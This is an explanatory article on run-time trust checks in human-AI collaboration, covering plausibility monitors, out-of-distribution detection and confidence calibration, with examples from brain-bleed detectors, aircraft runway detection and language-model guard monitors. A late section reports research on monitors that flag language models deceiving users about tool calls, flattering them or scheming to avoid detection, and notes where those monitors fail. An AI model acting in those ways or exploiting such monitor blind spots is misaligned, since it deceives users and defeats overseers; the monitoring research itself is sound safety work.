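# Run-time trust checks in human-AI collaboration: plausibility checks, confidence scores and explanations

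## What it means to check trust while a system runs

Run-time trust checks help people decide, case by case, whether to rely on an artificial intelligence (AI) system they are working with. Run time is when the system is in use, as opposed to when engineers design, train or test it. There are four main methods. Plausibility checks test whether an input or output could be right, without comparing it to the right answer. Confidence scores estimate the chance that an answer is right. Explanations describe how the system arrived at an output. The fourth method is to repeatedly estimate whether a person's trust in the system fits its performance.

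A simple case from emergency medicine can introduce the basic terms. A patient comes in after a fall, and a radiologist reads a computed tomography (CT) scan of the head to check for bleeding inside the skull (intracranial haemorrhage). Software analyses the same images. If it detects signs of a bleed, it marks the scan as suspicious; otherwise it adds nothing. The radiologist can take the mark into account or ignore it, but writes the report and is responsible for it. Suppose the software marks a scan on which the radiologist can find only a small bright spot that looks like calcium. The radiologist then has a few minutes to work out whether the software's mark or their own reading is wrong.

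### Reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reliance

Reliability is how often the system is right on a given task under given conditions. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) reports how one bleed detector performed on 61,704 head scans in a practice whose radiologists read scans remotely. The tool detected 75.6% of the bleeds and left 92.1% of the bleed-free scans unmarked, with an overall accuracy of 91.7%.

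Trustworthiness includes every property that justifies relying on a system. Reliability is the main one, but ease of checking also counts. For example, a tool that outlines the suspected bleed on a scan is easier to check than an equally accurate tool that only marks the scan.

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the system's output or leaving it unchecked. On Lee and See's account, beliefs about the system shape trust and trust shapes the intention to rely, but workload and lack of time can still stop the person from acting on that intention.

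In the hospital, reliability, trustworthiness, trust and reliance can easily change separately. Suppose the department starts to receive more patients who have had brain surgery. The literature review *Deep learning in neurosurgery* describes a test on 3,605 scans in which earlier brain surgery lowered a commercial detector's accuracy. The tool then loses reliability and some of its trustworthiness, while the radiologist's trust and habits stay the same. An update that removed the outline around the suspected bleed would lower trustworthiness without changing the hit rate. A week of false alarms can reduce trust in a tool whose reliability has not changed. Reliance can also change while trust stays the same. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) reports a survey of 65 radiologists in which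 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool, and a radiologist who feels this way may accept a mark they do not believe.

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Over-trust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants, under-trust is less, and trust calibration is the process of matching trust to reliability. Lee and See add two requirements that matter for run-time checks. Trust should have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and temporal specificity, so that it follows capability from moment to moment instead of settling at a long-run average. A radiologist who trusted the detector at 91.7% on every scan would be well calibrated on average but could not tell a good mark from a bad one.

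### Why testing before deployment is not enough

Developers and regulators test these tools before hospitals buy them, but the results describe performance only under the test conditions. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared version 1.0 of RAPID ICH, a commercial bleed detector, the stated sensitivity (the share of bleeds detected) was 89.9% and the specificity (the share of bleed-free scans left unmarked) was 94.3%. Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, checked it on 844 consecutive scans from a Danish emergency department. Sensitivity was close to the stated figure, at 87.3%, but specificity was much lower, at 74%.

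The tool correctly marked 55 bleeds there but raised 203 false alarms. Thickening of the membrane around the brain explained 71 of the false alarms, and calcium deposits in the choroid plexus, the tissue that makes the brain's fluid, explained another 58. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. A first-year trainee, reading the same scans without the tool, did better on both measures. The results come from one hospital with one scanner and a version of the software that the manufacturer has since replaced, so 74% is a poor guide to other sites. It was still the relevant figure for that department in those months, and the department could not have anticipated it from the clearance data.

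Conditions also vary within a single hospital. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* reports higher sensitivity for patients with neurological symptoms, higher specificity for trauma patients, and weaker performance during night shifts.

Even if nothing shifted, an average would hide how reliable the tool is on a particular scan. Only 2.7% of the scans in *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* showed a bleed, so software that never marked anything would have been right 97.3% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the actual tool. The tool was also much less reliable when it marked a scan than when it didn't. Its marks were right about 21% of the time (1,192 scans with a bleed and 4,464 without), while the scans it left unmarked were free of a bleed more than 99% of the time (52,281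 without a bleed and 384 with one). Even the 21% is an average that groups large, obvious haemorrhages with specks of calcium, so the radiologist looking at the bright spot needs something that varies from one scan to the next.

### From signal to intervention

Run-time trust checks follow a common sequence. Each check uses a threshold to turn a signal that varies with the case into a category, then gives a person an alert or explanation. The person makes a judgement and may then intervene, for example by overriding the output. Sometimes the sequence ends in deferral, which means that a person decides the case instead of the system.

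Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a mechanism of this kind for an FDA-cleared detector whose inner workings they could not inspect. It is a monitor, a component that watches another system at run time and accepts or flags each case. They trained five other neural networks to detect bleeds, and the monitor uses the share of the five that agree with the detector. When the detector reports a bleed, confidence increases if all five agree, stays the same if three or four agree, and decreases if two or fewer agree. When the detector reports no bleed, confidence decreases only if all five disagree. If confidence decreases, the radiologist would set the detector's answer aside and read the scan as usual.

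The monitor's signal is useful because the detector was wrong more often when the networks disagreed with it. Across 2,919 scans, the detector was wrong 592 times, or about 20%. Its error rate was 8.5% (138 of 1,617 scans) when all five networks agreed with it and 35% (454 of 1,302) when at least one disagreed. But nearly a quarter of all the errors occurred under full agreement, the monitor's most reassuring reading. Most of these involved an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. Images that mislead one network tend to mislead others trained for the same task, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

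How well a threshold works can depend on how common the condition is in a ward. Fang and colleagues calculated the effect of reviewing flagged scans that the detector had classified as clear. If 30% of patients had a bleed, the reviews would raise accuracy by a relative 3.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%. If only 5% did, the gain would be 0.41% and the false-alarm rate 1.4%.

Alerts can also fail because they arrive late or because users distrust them. Seven of the 65 radiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues complained that the tool's output was sometimes late or missing when they dictated their reports. While 50.8% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their own reading, only 3.1% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression, which is when an alert can contribute most. Their attitude is not unreasonable, given how many marks are false, but if they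 behave as they answered, even a correct alert will seldom change a report. A questionnaire records only what people say about themselves, which is one reason why the measurement of trust and reliance needs separate treatment.

Whether a person can intervene after noticing an error depends on the setting. A radiologist can write a different report. Someone supervising a faster process may see the error but lack the time, authority or controls to stop it.

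An error gets corrected only if it triggers an alert and people notice the alert, judge it correctly and intervene successfully. The share of errors corrected is the product of the success rates of these four steps, each measured among the errors that passed the previous one. At least one network disagreed on 77% of the detector's errors. If every such case raised an alert, which is more generous than the actual thresholds, and each of the three human steps worked 80% of the time, people would correct about 39% of the errors. Fang and colleagues' estimates of improved accuracy assume that radiologists get every flagged case right.

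### Oversight as monitoring plus intervention

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, fit this kind of chain into a general account of human oversight. They define oversight as deliberate human activity that reduces the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and divide it into monitoring and intervention. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. Some oversight happens over weeks, such as when a safety officer looks for a gradual decline in performance. Run-time checks support immediate oversight, in which someone can correct a single output before it does harm. One person can be both user and overseer, as the radiologist is.

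On this account, monitoring is a signal detection task. The overseer gathers cues, some informative and some not, until the evidence is strong enough to justify acting. This requires that cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the overseer also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available and have tolerable drawbacks.

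Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals, each more demanding than the last. The first is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, if the detector cannot process a scan, the radiologist reads it unaided. The second is error detection, in which the person has to recognise that the system's answer is wrong, even though it may look normal, and decide whether to override it. The third is synergy, in which people override wrong outputs and leave right ones alone consistently enough that person and system together outperform either alone.

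In bleed detection, AI tools and radiologists can miss different cases, so together they could find more than either would alone. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,409 scans from Moscow hospitals. The radiologists found all 45 bleeds that commercial tools missed, and the tools had marked all 12 that the radiologists missed. The radiologists had access to the tools' results when they wrote their reports, so in those 12 cases either nobody opened the correct result or somebody dismissed it. The study cannot show how much the tools helped, because no group of radiologists worked without them. A comparison that did include unaided reading, covered by the trade outlet Radiology Business in *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, found no significant difference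 over 9,954 scans. Radiologists were 99.2% accurate with AI and 99.5% accurate without it, which left little room for AI to improve their accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. The risk is greater where the law requires a human overseer, as the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

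### Earlier findings on people and automation

Most of these difficulties are older than modern AI. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting or rejecting it). As an example of misuse, Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who refused to use automated controllers that could have helped them. Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, which they traced to designers who balanced false alarms against misses without considering how rare the condition is. The bleed detector fits that description closely, since about four in five of its marks are false.

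Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary information, even when that information is correct. It can lead a radiologist to report a bleed because a tool marked one, despite contrary evidence in the scan (an error of commission), or to miss a bleed because the tool did not mark it (an error of omission). Only 6.2% of the radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey said they examined a scan less thoroughly after a negative result, though people are not always aware of such a habit or willing to report it.

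Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people are badly suited to monitoring. Drawing on vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm stops working. The 138 scans on which all five of Fang and colleagues' networks matched a wrong answer are a modern form of that problem. Bainbridge also argued that operators who only supervise lose the skills they need to take over, and that if an organisation installed the computer because its decisions are better than theirs, they have no sound basis for rejecting one. The radiologist is better placed than most overseers, because reading every scan maintains the skill and provides an independent opinion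 to compare with the machine's output.

### Two questions for every mechanism

A useful run-time mechanism therefore needs a signal that predicts errors, so that the system is wrong more often when the signal is bad. It also needs to lead people to override more of the wrong outputs without also overriding more of the right ones. A mechanism that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other. The agreement score of Fang and colleagues predicts errors, with a known blind spot, but they did not test whether radiologists would act on it. The reverse is more dangerous, because people can act on a persuasive display that looks like evidence of trustworthiness but has no connection to whether the answer in front of them is right.

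## Plausibility checks on inputs, model behaviour and outputs

Plausibility checks have no correct answer to compare with, so they look for deviations, such as an image far darker than any in the training data or a runway that vanishes between two video frames. They can therefore flag unusual cases that are not errors and miss errors that look normal.

### The engineering origin

Safety engineers used plausibility checks on machines long before anyone applied them to neural networks. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers malfunctioning hardware. *Trust Your Generator* (2024), a paper on monitoring image classifiers, describes an arrangement in the standard that runs a safety-critical function alongside its inverse and monitors both with a plausibility function. Suppose a controller calculates the current an electric motor needs to deliver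 a requested torque. A second routine calculates the torque that the actual current should produce. If that torque differs from the request by more than a set tolerance, something is faulty, and the vehicle moves to a safe state in which the driver keeps control.

An independent sensor allows a similar check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a human. Engineers can turn that goal into a short, easily verified rule that compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle a laser detects.

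Deep neural networks are difficult to check by inverting the model or by comparing it with a redundant one. An image classifier discards information at every stage, so many different images lead to the same output and no exact inverse exists. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to a deep network, so there is nothing simpler to compare it with. Engineers also cannot write useful safety rules about the network's internal values, because they cannot tell what a given neuron's value means for safety.

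Rules about raw sensor data can also fail because the data may not directly show the distinction a rule depends on. Ferreira and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser detects both without telling them apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. The camera image contains the information needed to distinguish them, but extracting it is the network's own task. Designers have therefore turned to monitors that learn from data what normal operation looks like.

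### Unspecified, unfamiliar and wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses a traffic-sign detector to distinguish several ways an input can cause trouble. If the developers built the detector for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which they specified that it should work. A rare European sign is inside the ODD but may be out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data, if very few training images show it. A sign that the detector failed to learn because of how its developers trained it is out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning that this particular model gives a wrong output for it.

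Of these terms, only OMS refers to correctness. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the true answer for input x. A perfect monitor would accept every input in D_f and reject all others. The scope belongs to one model, so retraining can change it even if the ODD and the training data stay the same. Nobody can compute it during use, since that would require the true answers. An OMS monitor can therefore only estimate whether an input is in scope.

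### How the three monitors work

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each type for a system that uses a camera to help an aircraft land. A small object-detection network draws a box around the runway in each image, and the system works out the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image. The monitors run in sequence, and an image passes only if all three accept it.

The ODD monitor applies fixed rules to the aircraft's position and attitude, which in flight would come from satellite and inertial sensors. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Roll and yaw must stay within 10 degrees of zero, and pitch must be between 0 and 8 degrees nose-down. If any value is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the network processes it. Of the three monitors,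 this one is closest to traditional engineering, because people can read and certify its rules. The full ODD also requires clear daylight and good weather, but the image data contained no weather information, so the monitor could not check for it.

The OOD monitor examines the image itself. It follows a method from Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, and measures four properties. Brightness is the average grey level, and saturation is the average strength of colour. The edge measure is the share of pixels at which a filter finds a sharp transition. Entropy measures how varied the grey levels are:

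H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i),

where p(i) is the share of pixels with grey level i, from 0 to 255. A uniformly grey image has an entropy of 0, while one that uses all 256 levels equally has the maximum, 8. For each property, the designers fit a curve to the values in the training images and set limits that cut off the extremes, for example the outermost 1%. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four values is outside the limits. An image with an odd combination of individually normal values gets through.

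The OMS monitor examines the network's internal features. The designers run the network on the training images and, for each correct detection, record the list of values in the last layer before the output. They group similar lists together and, for each group, store the lowest and highest value at each position in the list. These limits define a multidimensional box for each group. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if the list for a new detection falls outside all the boxes.

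Using only correct detections keeps the boxes tight. Guérin and colleagues found that training examples a network misclassifies tend to be outliers, which stretch the boxes. On average across 54 test scenarios, leaving out these examples raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68%.

Consistency checks compare a model's outputs with one another or with known facts about the scene. Dario and colleagues class them as OMS monitors because they examine what the model produces. Some test whether a box has a plausible position and shape, while others look for objects that appear or vanish between frames. During an approach, for instance, the runway should grow steadily larger in the image, so if its box disappears for one frame, the detector has probably made a mistake. Someone who knows the application has to write these rules.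 The rules miss errors that stay the same across frames, so a detector that mistook the same taxiway for the runway in every frame would pass. The runway experiment treated each image separately and did not test these checks.

### What the monitors caught in the runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in the training data. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or if the overlap between its box and the true one was less than 70% of the area the two covered together. By this strict standard, 20.2% of the images contained errors.

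They scored each monitor on three measures, each a share of the whole image set. Safety gain is the share of images that contain an error and that the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share that contain an error and that the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share that contain no error but that the monitor rejects. With all three monitors running, safety gain was 9.7%, residual hazard 10.5% and availability cost 31.1%.

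Someone relying on the system needs to know how often an alarm is right and how far to trust an image that passes, both of which can be calculated from the published figures. The share of alarms that are right is the safety gain divided by all rejections (9.7 out of 40.8). The error rate among accepted images is the residual hazard divided by all acceptances (10.5 out of 59.2).

| Monitors in use | Images rejected | Errors caught | Alarms that were right | Error rate among accepted images |
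|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 22% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 21% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 10.6% | 20% | 38% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OMS | 27.7% | 37% | 27% | 17.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about 48% of the errors, but only about 24% of their alarms were correct. They rejected two in five images, yet the error rate among the accepted images fell only from 20.2% to about 17.7%, so a pilot would have little more reason to trust an accepted image than an unmonitored one.

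A monitor that rejected images at random would be right in about 20.2% of its alarms, and it would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The ODD and OOD monitors did barely better than this. The OMS monitor did roughly twice as well as chance, and it caught about as many errors as the OOD monitor with a little over half as many rejections. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two removed a further 13.1% of the images. About 18% of these contained errors, which was also the error rate among the images that the other two accepted. On this set, the OOD monitor therefore reduced availability without making the accepted images any more reliable.

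The figures only weakly support Dario and colleagues' conclusion that the monitors complement each other. They base it on the gains from different monitors nearly adding up when the monitors are combined. But if each monitor caught its share of the errors independently of the others, the three together would catch about 51%, slightly more than they did. Monitors that picked images at random would also overlap very little.

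These figures don't reflect one justification for the ODD monitor. Nobody has shown that the network works outside the ODD, so a correct output there is partly luck. The monitors were also deliberately simple, since the experiment was meant to illustrate a classification of methods. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

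### Damaged images and broken limits

OOD monitors catch a much larger share of errors on damaged images, but they can do so by rejecting nearly every image. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues altered the same 2,212 images with five types of corruption, including fog, blur and random noise, at three levels of severity. Under the heaviest noise, the network made errors on 81.6% of the images, and the OOD monitor caught them all by rejecting every image, including the 18.4% that the network had processed correctly. In five of the 15 conditions, the monitor had a perfect catch rate because it accepted no images. Under the lightest noise, it rejected 99.8% of the images, although the network was right on about 68% of them.

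Rejecting everything can be the correct response to a failing camera. The monitor then works as a useful fault detector for the sensor, but a perfect score does not mean that it can tell good outputs from bad ones. It can also miss serious damage. Under medium frosted blur, which imitates frosted glass, the network made errors on 38.6% of the images. The OOD monitor rejected only 19.4% of the images, and 31% of its alarms were right, so it did worse than random rejection. The monitor will miss any corruption that leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual limits, however much it affects the network.

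The OMS monitor failed in the opposite circumstances, catching only about 6% of the errors under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues think this is because the monitor relies on the network's own features, which the noise also disturbs. They recommend filtering out obviously abnormal images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

Torens and colleagues obtained a much better result for ODD rules in flight. They flew a drone as a stand-in for an air taxi and used a network to detect people, represented by mannequins, on the landing site. The ODD covered heights of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and a camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The drone took 6,993 images over 12 flights, and the researchers labelled a random 587 of them. Across all 587, precision (the share of detections that were right) was 0.74 and recall (the share of mannequins found) was 0.51.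 For the images inside the ODD, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.87.

The size of the violations probably explains much of the difference from the runway experiment. The researchers deliberately broke the limits by a wide margin, with one flight at 80 metres and two with the camera tilted by 45 degrees. People look tiny from 80 metres, which makes them harder for the network to detect. An ODD rule predicts errors when its limits mark where the task becomes harder for the network, but limits that engineers set for other reasons may have little to do with its errors. Torens and colleagues do not report how many correct detections the filter discarded, so its effect on availability is unknown.

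On the last flight, three layers of transparent tape covered the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the edge measure never rose above 0.01, compared with a minimum of 0.1 on the other flights. A single threshold on the edge measure would have separated the taped flight from the others.

The design also involves the pilot. When the monitor filters out an image, a warning light comes on, and a counter shows how many images it has filtered out in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always has the camera picture and can look for people directly and abort the flight. This fits guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which asks designers to warn users of unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. The monitor was not yet connected to the autopilot, and the flights did not measure how well pilots responded to the warnings.

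### Why a perfect OOD detector would still miss errors

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector to test whether OOD monitors only need better ways to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They paired each of three standard image collections with nine sources of OOD images, making 27 datasets, and ran two network architectures on all of them. Some of the OOD images showed classes the network had never learned, some had altered brightness, blur or resolution, and some contained small changes designed to fool the network. Since the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could calculate how well a perfect detector would perform.

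Across the 18 experiments with novel classes, the perfect detector had a median recall below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Novel classes should be the easiest case, because a network cannot correctly classify an object it has no label for. For altered images and deliberate attacks, recall was lower still, and the detector also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

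Even 0.93 is too favourable, because it depends on how many novel images the test contains. One network in the study classified 93.7% of its ordinary test images correctly, so it made about 630 errors per 10,000. With 10,000 images of novel classes added, a perfect OOD detector would catch 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 added, it would catch 100 of 730, or 14%. A system that rarely receives novel inputs makes most of its errors on familiar ones, which an OOD detector does not flag.

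There is also no agreed point at which an image becomes OOD. When Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of test images in steps, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Calling the first step OOD would mean rejecting four correct answers for every wrong one. The researchers therefore argue that monitors should be judged by the errors they catch. This can change which monitor looks best. In their comparison of six, the box method clearly had the highest recall for errors but did not stand out at recognising OOD images.

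OOD checks are worth keeping as a first filter because they protect against conditions nobody included in the tests, such as a damaged lens, and need no examples of failure. But an image passing the check does not justify assuming that the network is probably right about it.

### Monitors that predict failure directly

If the aim is to catch errors, designers can train a monitor on examples of them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, did this for a network that detects people in photographs. They labelled each training image as unsafe if the network had missed anyone and safe otherwise. The monitor combines the network's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model that learned from images without labels. It converts the two sources into two lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and measures the angle θ between them:

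cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Training makes the angle small when the network finds everyone and large when it misses someone. The second model thus serves as an independent source, somewhat like the redundant sensor.

On 2,693 ordinary photographs, the monitor had an AUROC of 92.9%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse score than a randomly chosen success. Three OOD methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%, while guessing would score 50%. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of safe images, 84.5% of the people in the accepted images were found, compared with 64.3% across all images.

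Part of this advantage comes from the failure labels, which the OOD methods did not have. Zimmermann and colleagues also trained a simpler classifier with the same labels on the DINO features alone, and it reached 69.1%, so combining the two sources helped as well. The 84.5% and 64.3% figures describe different sets of images. The network has more chances to miss someone in an image with many people, so the monitor presumably rejects crowded scenes more often, and those scenes still need another form of checking.

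The new monitor's advantage shrank on cartoons, sketches, paintings and other unfamiliar styles. Without a monitor, the network found 29.1% of the people in these images on average. It found 34.2% in the images that the new monitor accepted and 32.8% in those that the best OOD method accepted. On sketches, one OOD method beat the new monitor by 34.1% to 29.5%, which suggests that unfamiliarity does predict errors when the change is extreme. With a threshold chosen on ordinary photographs, no method made the accepted images safe, since the network still missed about two thirds of the people in them.

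*Trust Your Generator* describes an approximate inverse, a second network that reconstructs the original image from a classifier's internal features. The reconstruction is meant to go wrong when the classifier is given an image it can't handle reliably. A monitor then compares the original, the reconstruction and the features. It reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable inputs) of 99.52% on test images that included unfamiliar objects, altered photographs and deliberate attacks. However, its training had included shifts of these kinds, and the classifier's ordinary mistakes were the hardest to detect. Most of the useful information came from the original image, and the features and reconstruction together added only about 4% to accuracy.

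A monitor can also score highly on a test that does not involve ordinary errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the internal features of a runway model into 512 recurring patterns. Its monitor checks whether enough of the patterns that normally accompany a runway are present. Using only 34 patterns, the monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 in distinguishing images that contained the runway from images cropped so that all four runway corners were out of the frame.

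The result shows that the monitor can detect whether there is a runway to locate, but not whether it can distinguish good estimates of the runway's position from bad ones. The model's median error was 1.9 pixels, but its mean error was 4.4, so some estimates were much worse than the typical one. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's calculated position off by hundreds of metres. The test did not cover whether the monitor catches these errors, which are the ones a pilot would most need to be warned about.

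### Checks on language models and agents

Ordinary software can often check parts of a language model's output. A format check tests whether the output has the required structure, for example whether an agent has called a tool that exists and supplied a valid date. It won't catch a correctly formatted booking for the wrong day. A source check tests whether each cited document exists and contains the quoted words. This catches invented references, but a real document may still not support the claim attached to it.

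The usual check for program code is to run tests. A failed test means that either the code or the test is wrong, and a passed test covers only the inputs tried. If the same model wrote both the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can affect both. For agents, software can also log what each tool returned and compare it with what the agent tells the user.

A plausibility check can give a reason to reject an output, but passing one never establishes that the output is right. A proof checker such as Lean provides a stronger guarantee because it verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If it accepts the proof, the formal statement is established, though that statement may not express what people meant.

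Cross-model checks give the same question to a second model and treat disagreement as a warning. They work only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The five networks that monitored the bleed detector all agreed with it on nearly a quarter of its errors, and language models can also share errors.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found this with guard models, which read a conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests whether monitors can recognise kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. The researchers trained their own guard models on a restricted set of conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure absent from that set, such as deceiving users about tool calls, flattering them excessively and scheming to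 avoid detection. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

A guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight language model, caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of a familiar kind but only 38.8% on average across seven unfamiliar kinds. Taking the highest score from five guard models did not raise that average (it was 37.1%), because the five gave very similar scores.

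Feng and colleagues then added OOD detectors. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text poorly. The other uses the guard model's internal activations x and calculates their Mahalanobis distance from those of safe training conversations:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the average of the safe activations and Σ describes how they vary together. A conversation gets a high value if its activations depart from the usual pattern, even when each number is within its normal range. The final score is the guard model's score plus a weighted OOD score. The researchers chose the largest weight that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught.

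Adding the Mahalanobis detector raised average recall on unfamiliar failures from 38.8% to 44.8%, and adding both detectors raised it to 45.7%. With another family of models, the best combination at 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a guard model about 20 times larger that had no OOD detector. With both detectors, recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0% for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and from 37.1% to 51.4% for scheming, but it stayed below 3% for insecure code and the two kinds of deception about tools.

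Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a lie of a few words barely affects it. In one kind of deception, the assistant told the user that a tool call had succeeded when it had returned an error. Comparing the assistant's claim with the tool's log would check for this directly, though Feng and colleagues did not test that method.

The improvement also came with more false alarms on unfamiliar conversations, which the 1% false-alarm rate does not cover. When the researchers translated harmless conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. With the perplexity detector added it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis detector 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data cut its false alarms to 7.6% without lowering recall. This fix is easy, but until someone notices the problem and confirms that the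 conversations are harmless, users who write in an unfamiliar language would set off an alarm almost every time.

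## Confidence scores as estimates of whether an answer is right

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates the chance that an answer is right. Every answer gets one, whereas a monitor only accepts or flags a case. People can decide how many answers they have time to check and start with the lowest scores. This works only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones, and the average score can match a model's overall accuracy even when they don't.

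### Calibration and discrimination

A model has good confidence calibration if its scores match how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p from 0 to 1,

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y is the correct one and P̂ is the model's confidence. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right.

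Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. Researchers sort n answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence, conf(B), with the share of its answers that are right, acc(B):

ECE = Σ (|B| / n) · |acc(B) − conf(B)|.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

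Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is again AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 0.8 has an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5, so someone with time to check one answer in five might as well pick at random. A model that gives every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98 has an AUROC of 1, but 0.98 is far too high for answers that are always wrong. Engineers can correct this second model's scores by using labelled cases to measure how often answers with each score are right. The same method can't fix the constant 0.8, because every answer has the same score.

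Nearly constant confidence scores also occur in practice. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models for proofs in theoretical computer science and for their confidence that a verifier would accept each one. Claude Opus 4.8, at one setting, had 2.0% of its proofs accepted and a calibration error of 1.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, had 18.1% accepted and an error of 10.8%. A model with as few accepted proofs as Opus can get a similarly low error by giving every proof a confidence near zero, which would not help anyone find the few good proofs.

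The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², with right answers counted as 1 and wrong ones as 0. It reflects both properties, so a poor score doesn't show which one is at fault. Lower scores are better. If both models are right 80% of the time, the one that always reports 0.8 scores 0.16, while the one with perfect separation scores a worse 0.19.

### Selective prediction

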